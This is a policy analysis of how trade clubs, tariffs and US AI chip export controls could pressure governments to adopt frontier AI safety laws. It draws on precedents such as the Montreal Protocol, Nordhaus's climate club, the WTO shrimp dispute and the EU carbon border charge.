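| Other countries already in the club | Yearly cost of staying out | Yearly cost of joining | Cheaper choice |
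|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1.8 billion | Stay out |
| 2 | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion | Stay out |
| 4 | $2.0 billion | $1.8 billion | Join |
| 9 | $4.5 billion | $1.8 billion | Join |

The club is stable with either no members or all ten. If nobody has joined, no country has a reason to go first. If all ten have joined, a country that left would save $1.8 billion but lose $4.5 billion. A club with two members would collapse, while one with five would grow until every country had joined. Without the trade restrictions, every member would do better by leaving, however many others were in the club.

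The economist William Nordhaus tested this idea on climate policy in 2015, using a model with 15 regions. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In the model, the only clubs that were stable without a tariff were those that did almost nothing about emissions. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $50, this took a tariff of about 5% or more, and at $100 even a 10% tariff left much of the world outside.

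These results favour starting an AI club with modest duties, such as risk assessments and incident reports. They also show a drawback of limiting the penalty to AI products. Nordhaus chose a tariff on all imports because a tariff on carbon content alone would affect too little trade to change a government's decision. Trager and colleagues would restrict AI goods, which would hurt a country with a large AI industry but have little effect on one that only buys AI from abroad. Nordhaus also assumed that governments would change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation.

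### The Montreal Protocol

The best real example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Starting in 1990, members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members, and they later had to ban exports to non-members too. They also agreed to restrict products that contained the chemicals. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it followed the rules.

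The Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, could not take effect until countries using at least two-thirds of the world's supply had ratified it, so no small group had to restrict trade with most of the market. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members created a fund to pay developing countries' costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

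The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions were essential to this success because they made it harder for countries to stay outside the protocol and profit from selling CFCs. But the fund mattered too, and the world's largest CFC maker, the American company DuPont, did not need coercing. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and DuPont supported international limits before the protocol was signed and expected to sell the substitutes. The restrictions therefore kept smaller producers from undercutting an agreement that the main producers already wanted.

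Members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because a customs officer could not tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board.

### If the largest producer stays outside

Suppose that one country in the invented example does as much trade as four of the others. It refuses to join and restricts trade with every member in return. If five of the six small countries have joined, the sixth loses $2.5 billion by staying out. But joining now costs $1.8 billion for the rules and $2 billion in retaliation, or $3.8 billion in total. The sixth country therefore stays out, and each of the five has the same reason to leave.

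Even if Washington did not retaliate, an AI club without the United States would put its members' own companies at a disadvantage. Most leading developers are American, so if members refused AI from uncertified countries, their companies would lose access to most of the best models while competitors in the United States kept using them. Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could buy substitutes from other members.

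A weaker penalty might be easier to sustain. For example, members could let models from certified countries onto the market faster and require extra tests for the others. American developers would then have a reason to ask the US government for a safety law, and European companies would keep access to American models. But faster access would have to be worth more to the developers than the law would cost them, and avoiding a delay of a few weeks might not be.

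Members could also certify California. Many of the leading American developers have their headquarters there, and it already has a frontier safety law. But California cannot sign a treaty, and Congress could override its law. The state also lets developers write their own safety frameworks, which might fall short of the club's standards.

China would also have to join. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty needs both countries to be effective. But some Chinese institutions would prefer to avoid clubs altogether. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state bodies, calls for a system centred on the United Nations. It criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that has not stopped AI from spreading. A UN system would include everyone and give poorer countries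 more say, but it would also suit a country that expects to be the target of restrictions.

### What makes AI harder to control than CFCs

Customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs at a port, but they can't stop an AI service that runs on a server in another country. Governments can still restrict such services in other ways. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The order worked because OpenAI wanted Italian customers and had assets that European regulators could reach. A small foreign provider that had no such assets and didn't want Italian customers could ignore an order like this, and determined users could get around a block by hiding their location.

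Weights are even harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. A club could stop its banks and hospitals from using an uncertified model, because they keep records and fear fines. It could do little about a criminal who had already downloaded one. The restrictions might still persuade the developer's government to regulate the next model before release.

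Tracing AI through the supply chain would resemble the task that the members of the Montreal Protocol gave up. A car's designers might use one model to write its software, another to plan the factory and a third to answer suppliers' emails, and an inspector could see none of this in the finished car. Trager and colleagues accept that software will require new kinds of export control. A workable rule would probably cover AI services and products that contain a model, but not goods merely designed with one.

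Certification also requires some way to recognise good regulation. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they noticed an unexpected rise in emissions that later research traced largely to eastern China. There is no comparable measurement for AI. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot "act as a 'certification' function" for a model's safety. A model that cannot do the dangerous tasks in a test is probably safe in that respect, but small changes to the questions can alter the result, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm.

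Auditing countries avoids having to certify each model as safe. Auditors could check that a regulator had enough staff, received incident reports and had the power to stop a release. But to know whether it used that power well, they would still have to judge its decisions about particular models. Otherwise, a government that wanted only a certificate could meet the other requirements and approve every release.

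*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) suggests sharing this work with private regulators. Governments would set the required results and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to hire one. A country could recognise tests that a licensed regulator had done elsewhere. This might attract more technical talent than a ministry could, and countries would not have to judge each other's entire legal systems. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator, so governments would have to audit the results, which would require some of the same expertise. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the developers that such regulators would oversee.

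### Protectionism and the shrimp dispute

A government could design safety standards to keep out foreign competitors. A club of countries with few leading developers would be especially open to the accusation of doing so if its rules fell mostly on American and Chinese companies. Trager and colleagues reply that trade law allows restrictions that protect life and health, and that internationally agreed standards would be easier to defend. They accept that the outcome of a dispute would depend on how well the controls reduced risk and whether a milder measure would work.

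A dispute about shrimp is the closest precedent, because it also involved certifying countries. The United States required its own fishing boats to protect sea turtles and banned shrimp from countries that did not do the same. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its appeals body accepted the aim of the ban but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. It had also refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the exporting country had no certificate.

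The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that worked equally well, and it won when Malaysia challenged the revised policy in 2001. An AI club would have a stronger legal case if it likewise accepted foreign laws that reach the same level of safety by other means, and had a procedure for admitting developers that meet the standards even though their governments do not. Admitting those developers would weaken the pressure on governments, since the best developers could gain market access without a national law.

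### The cost for poorer countries

Most countries have no frontier developer, so requiring them to pass a frontier safety law would create paperwork and do little for safety. The size of the burden depends on details that Trager and colleagues leave open. In one version of their import rule, a product's whole supply chain must be in certified countries. In another, any AI used to develop the product must have been trained in a certified country.

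A clothing factory in Bangladesh might use an American model to design patterns. Under the first version, Bangladesh would need a certificate before the factory could sell to club members. Under the second, only the United States would need one. The second version is much fairer, and it puts the pressure on the government that can supervise the developer.

The proposal also lets a country ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, which would cost less than building a specialised agency. In aviation, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train officials after an audit in 2016. Rich countries' patent offices gave similar training to poorer ones, but it mostly served foreign patent owners. Safety training would more plausibly benefit the recipient, though the club's richest members would still have written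 the standards. Trager and colleagues want both frontier and non-frontier states on the board, and suggest that the most advanced states might need more influence to take part at all.

### Retaliation and the EU's carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border charge is the closest existing thing to a climate club. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel, aluminium and cement have owed a charge on the carbon emitted in making them, roughly equal to what European producers pay. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad, so a foreign government can collect that money itself by introducing its own carbon price. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up a carbon market.

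AI safety rules offer foreign governments no such revenue. They also lack a unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a regulator could not calculate how much of a foreign safety law to credit. A carbon tax has such a unit, but Law360's *EU Must Walk Tightrope With Carbon Tax Under WTO Rules* notes that experts think treating all traders equally can be tricky in practice.

The United States has opposed the EU's carbon border charge anyway. In the trade deal of August 2025, the EU promised to work on applying the charge more flexibly and to address American concerns about its rules on companies' environmental and human rights reporting. A year later, the United States threatened action over the reporting rules, saying the EU had not kept its commitments, according to Wälde's *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* (2026). In October, it opened an inquiry into the carbon charge (reported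 by Euronews in *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers*, 2026). The inquiry also covers proposals to extend the charge to more goods, according to Law360.

The EU had designed the charge to treat foreign and European producers alike, and had already offered concessions on it. A ban on AI from uncertified countries would do far more damage, and to an industry that Washington considers strategic, so the American response would probably be stronger. The EU could threaten to retaliate, but its companies depend on American models and cloud services. However, an inquiry is only an early step towards a tariff, and the charge remains in force. A policy can survive American opposition if European industry wants it, and European steelmakers want foreign competitors to pay for carbon. European AI developers might support certification for similar reasons, but there are few of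 them.

### What the European Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's May 2026 resolution on AI and trade, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, asks the European Commission to seek basic safeguards, shared by all countries, against the most serious dangers of AI. A coalition of like-minded countries would move faster on standards stricter than that minimum.

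The resolution, which is not binding, calls for cooperation through a WTO working group on AI and provisions on regulatory cooperation in all future EU digital trade agreements. It also calls for the EU to invest with its partners in computing power, testing and training to help countries meet high standards. It does not call for tariffs or import bans against countries without AI safety laws, and it warns that differences between national rules could raise the cost of trade.

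One of the European Parliament's requests could conflict with American trade policy. The Parliament wants digital trade agreements to preserve regulators' access to AI systems, and to give independent researchers and civil society access to source code and algorithms. Malaysia and Indonesia have signed agreements with the United States that restrict demands for source code, with an exception for regulators but no clear one for outside researchers. Once those agreements are in force, either country might have to choose between its commitment to the United States and a new one to the EU.

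The proposed coalition could still become the core of a trade club if its members later agreed on penalties. It would first need a common safety standard and a way to check that members met it. The Parliament's plan for joint testing would help with both, and it gives other countries a reason to join before members need to threaten penalties.

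## Using AI chip exports to impose conditions abroad

The United States can also attach conditions to exports of the chips that developers need to train frontier models. It already attaches many, mostly to keep computing power away from China. None of the conditions described here requires a country to pass a frontier AI safety law or a developer to test a model for severe risks.

### Why chips give more direct leverage than tariffs

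Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share at 90%, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. Sensitive nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. A country that cannot get these chips therefore has almost no other suppliers to turn to, whereas one facing a tariff can look for other buyers.

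Licensing also makes the threat more credible. A president has to act to impose a tariff, and American importers then pay it. If a chip needs an export licence, the seller cannot ship it until officials approve, so officials can punish a country by not acting on the application.

In the earlier example of paper compliance, a sham saved the target $180 million a year and carried an expected punishment of $90 million. Suppose losing access to chips would cost the same $0.9 billion as the tariff, but the sender always stopped issuing licences when it detected a sham. The expected punishment would rise to $225 million, and the target would enforce the law. If the chance of detection fell from 25% to below 20%, the target would go back to the sham.

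The leverage weakens after delivery because officials cannot recall chips, but they can withhold the next shipment, and frontier developers always need more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a stockpile large enough to train a frontier model today would provide about a sixteenth of the computation needed to train one in two years, though it could still run existing models.

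### How US control reaches foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licences. It considers what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose.

The foreign direct product rule extends this control to goods made abroad. It covers an advanced chip if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the main equipment in the factory that made it is such a product. Suppose a South Korean company designs an AI chip, TSMC makes it in Taiwan and a Malaysian company buys it. The chip never enters the United States, but the sale is subject to American export rules if TSMC used the American technology covered by the rule.

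Foreign manufacturers usually comply because they need American tools and customers. When the United States used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Products subject to American rules need a licence only for some destinations, users and purposes.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the most ambitious conditions so far. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) divided the world into three groups. Eighteen partners, including Japan, Britain and Germany, would have had fairly free access to advanced chips. China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had almost none. Each remaining country could have imported chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equal to about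 50,000 Nvidia H100s.

A government could have doubled its country's limit by giving Washington assurances. Companies could also apply to have their data centres approved, which would have let them import chips outside the national limit. To qualify, they had to accept conditions such as these:

- They had to report twice a year how many chips they had and where.
- They could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies.
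- They had to store the weights of the most advanced closed models on dedicated machines and limit how quickly data could leave them.
- They had to vet staff, keep windows out of server areas, and have either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- They could not let anyone use the chips for human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance.

The stated reasons for the rule overlap with those for frontier safety laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. But the rule addressed these risks by controlling who could get the chips and weights. A company could have met every security condition and then released a dangerous model without testing it. The guidelines said they did not prevent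 anyone from intentionally publishing a model's weights.

Protecting weights from theft is one part of frontier safety, and the EU AI Act also requires it. The human rights condition is a useful precedent too, because it shows BIS was willing to regulate what approved data centres did with their chips. BIS could have used the same kind of condition to require safety tests before large training runs.

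No company ever had to comply with the rule. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### Gulf deals and sales to China

The Trump administration then negotiated with individual governments. In May 2025 it announced a deal with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for a very large data centre complex in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, subject to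 security and reporting requirements.

Washington think tanks focused on the same concerns in their advice. CNAS (2025) recommended safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing power. A country can meet that condition without having any law on dangerous models.

In January 2026 the administration also relaxed its policy on sales to China. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), officials consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of normally refusing them. Sales of a product to China cannot exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and buyers must screen remote users. An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment to check that the chips perform as described, but it does not examine any AI model.

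### The rules in force in December 2026

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy restricted chips could therefore train a model on them in Malaysia.

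*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The company is also suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Days later BIS issued new limits, which took effect on 19 November.

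According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings. Data centres that already provide this much computing power must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

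Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company in Malaysia can avoid the licence requirement that applies to its Malaysian competitor.

The new rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The table groups the main conditions by purpose.

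| Measure | Preventing diversion | Protecting model weights | Investment | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | National limits, chip counts, customer checks | Secure storage and limits on location | None | None |
| UAE deal, May 2025 | Promise to protect American technology | None announced | Matching data centres in the United States | None announced |
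| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Customer checks and lists of certain remote users | None | None | None; laboratories test only the chips |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Licences based on customers and destination | Repealed the earlier control | None | None |

The rule concerns diversion, so Malaysia could not get off the list of risky destinations by passing a frontier safety law. Trade concessions did not keep countries off the list either. Malaysia and Indonesia had signed Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, and Thailand announced the day after BIS released the rule that it had nearly finished one.

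The administration sees no contradiction between strict chip controls and opposition to AI safety regulation. Trump gave his APEC speech against "robust" regulation on the day the rule took effect.

### Pressing allies to copy American controls

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) proposes using trade leverage to spread a different kind of AI law, export controls. The plan says allies should adopt American controls and not "backfill", which means selling China what American companies no longer may. It recommends using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs against allies that backfill.

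A secondary tariff punishes a country for its trade with a third country. In August 2025, the United States added a 25% tariff on Indian goods over India's purchases of Russian oil. Suppose a Dutch company sold China parts for chipmaking machines. The foreign direct product rule would let the United States act against the company without the Dutch government's help, but only if the parts depended on American technology. A secondary tariff could work even if they did not, though it would also hurt Dutch exporters that had nothing to do with chips. It would need a new legal basis, because the tariff on India relied on the emergency powers that the Supreme Court has since ruled out for tariffs.

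The plan does not propose similar penalties for countries without AI safety laws. It criticises international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations" and calls on American diplomats to argue for rules that favour innovation. It recommends that the US government work with developers to test frontier models for weapons and cyber risks. It also recommends working with allies to have companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. These proposals would reduce severe risks, but the plan attaches no trade penalty to them.

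The United States can also use supply as a reward. An executive order issued alongside the plan called for an American AI Exports Program, which would offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models, software and applications. Federal agencies such as the Export-Import Bank could help finance them. The plan offers this technology to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance" and requires deals to meet security requirements and standards approved by the United States. A future administration could add safety tests to those standards. The programme would be closer to a bargain than a threat, unless Washington also refused to license chips bought separately.

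### Exchanging chips for safety commitments

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would put safety rules at the centre of such a bargain. The United States and its democratic allies would begin, and most other countries could join if they accepted three commitments:

1. Each member would regulate frontier AI in its own territory under common standards aimed at catastrophic risks.
2. The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, for example through cheap access to models, computing power or cash.
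3. Members would work together to keep high-risk AI away from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

Experts from an international body would inspect members, and members would assess one another. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its supply of advanced chips. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their frontier AI regulation.

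Sharing benefits makes the offer more attractive to countries without leading developers, but a member might collect a large shipment of chips and then leave, a danger O'Keefe recognises. Members could reduce this danger by sharing remote access to computing power, which they can switch off, and by delivering chips in stages.

The proposal also assumes that the most powerful members would obey their own rules. O'Keefe notes that governments may be lenient toward national champions, or develop frontier AI themselves for military reasons. If the United States did either, other members could not cut off its chips as easily as it could cut off theirs.

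### Whether members could check compliance

An inspector would need to know where the chips are, whether someone is using them to train a covered model, and whether the developer has assessed that model properly. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods that could help with these checks and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

| Method | What it can show | State of development in April 2026 |
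|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and technical records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, but only within each company |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training; 95% accuracy in tests | Usable with cooperative companies; nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Measuring electricity use | Where large data centres are operating | Usable for rough detection; cannot by itself tell AI training from climate modelling |
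| Meters built into chips | How much computation a chip has performed | Needs research; no working prototype |

Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for debugging, and someone who controls the machine could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun in April 2026, enough of them would be in use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in so few countries.

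An agreement could start with simpler checks. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording who owns it and auditing random samples. Ansari argues that treaty hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering.

Even a perfect meter would measure only how much computation took place. It could reveal that a developer had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without telling the regulator, but it would not help the regulator judge the quality of the developer's safety work.

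### Smuggling, lost sales and resentment

Smugglers can evade export controls by sending chips through a third country, and a Chinese company can evade them by renting chips remotely through a customer that hides who owns it. The November rule addresses remote access only if the exporter or operator knows who the real customer is. Tang reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed tracking chips.

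Controls also cost the exporting country's companies money. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that overly broad controls would cut American companies off from major markets and probably slow AI development, while removing most controls outside China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. It recommended continuing to give different groups of countries different levels of access and using chips to make deals with undecided states.

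Friendly countries resent being ranked. The Diffusion Rule's top group included only ten of the EU's 27 members and left out Poland, India and Israel. CNAS (2025) says the rule provoked a backlash among allies and partners. A safety agreement would need many of the same governments to cooperate, especially those whose companies make chips or chipmaking machines. They might more readily accept restrictions they had helped write than a ranking from Washington.

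Resentment also gives buyers a reason to look for Chinese chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most of them in China. That was too few to supply the rest of the world, though Huawei's capacity may have grown since. O'Keefe accepts that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined.

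### China's minerals and open-weight models

China has a similar hold over an earlier part of the supply chain. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign car factories soon ran short of magnets.

The United States agreed in July 2025 to license H20 sales again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese magnets. This suggests that China's export controls helped loosen American ones, though Nvidia had also lobbied for the sales. In October 2025 China announced that it would also require permission to export some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule does for some goods made abroad with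 American technology. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended the requirement for a year. A safety agreement that relied on withholding chips from China would risk the same kind of retaliation, which would also hurt members without their own supply of rare earths.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish the weights of capable models for free. Running these models still takes chips, but far fewer than training a new one. A government that mainly wants AI for its schools and offices therefore loses less by refusing an American condition than one that wants its own frontier developer.

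Open models can loosen export controls automatically. The Diffusion Rule covered only closed models trained with more computation than it would take to match the best open model. If a Chinese developer had released a better open model, American developers could have exported the weights of more of their closed models.
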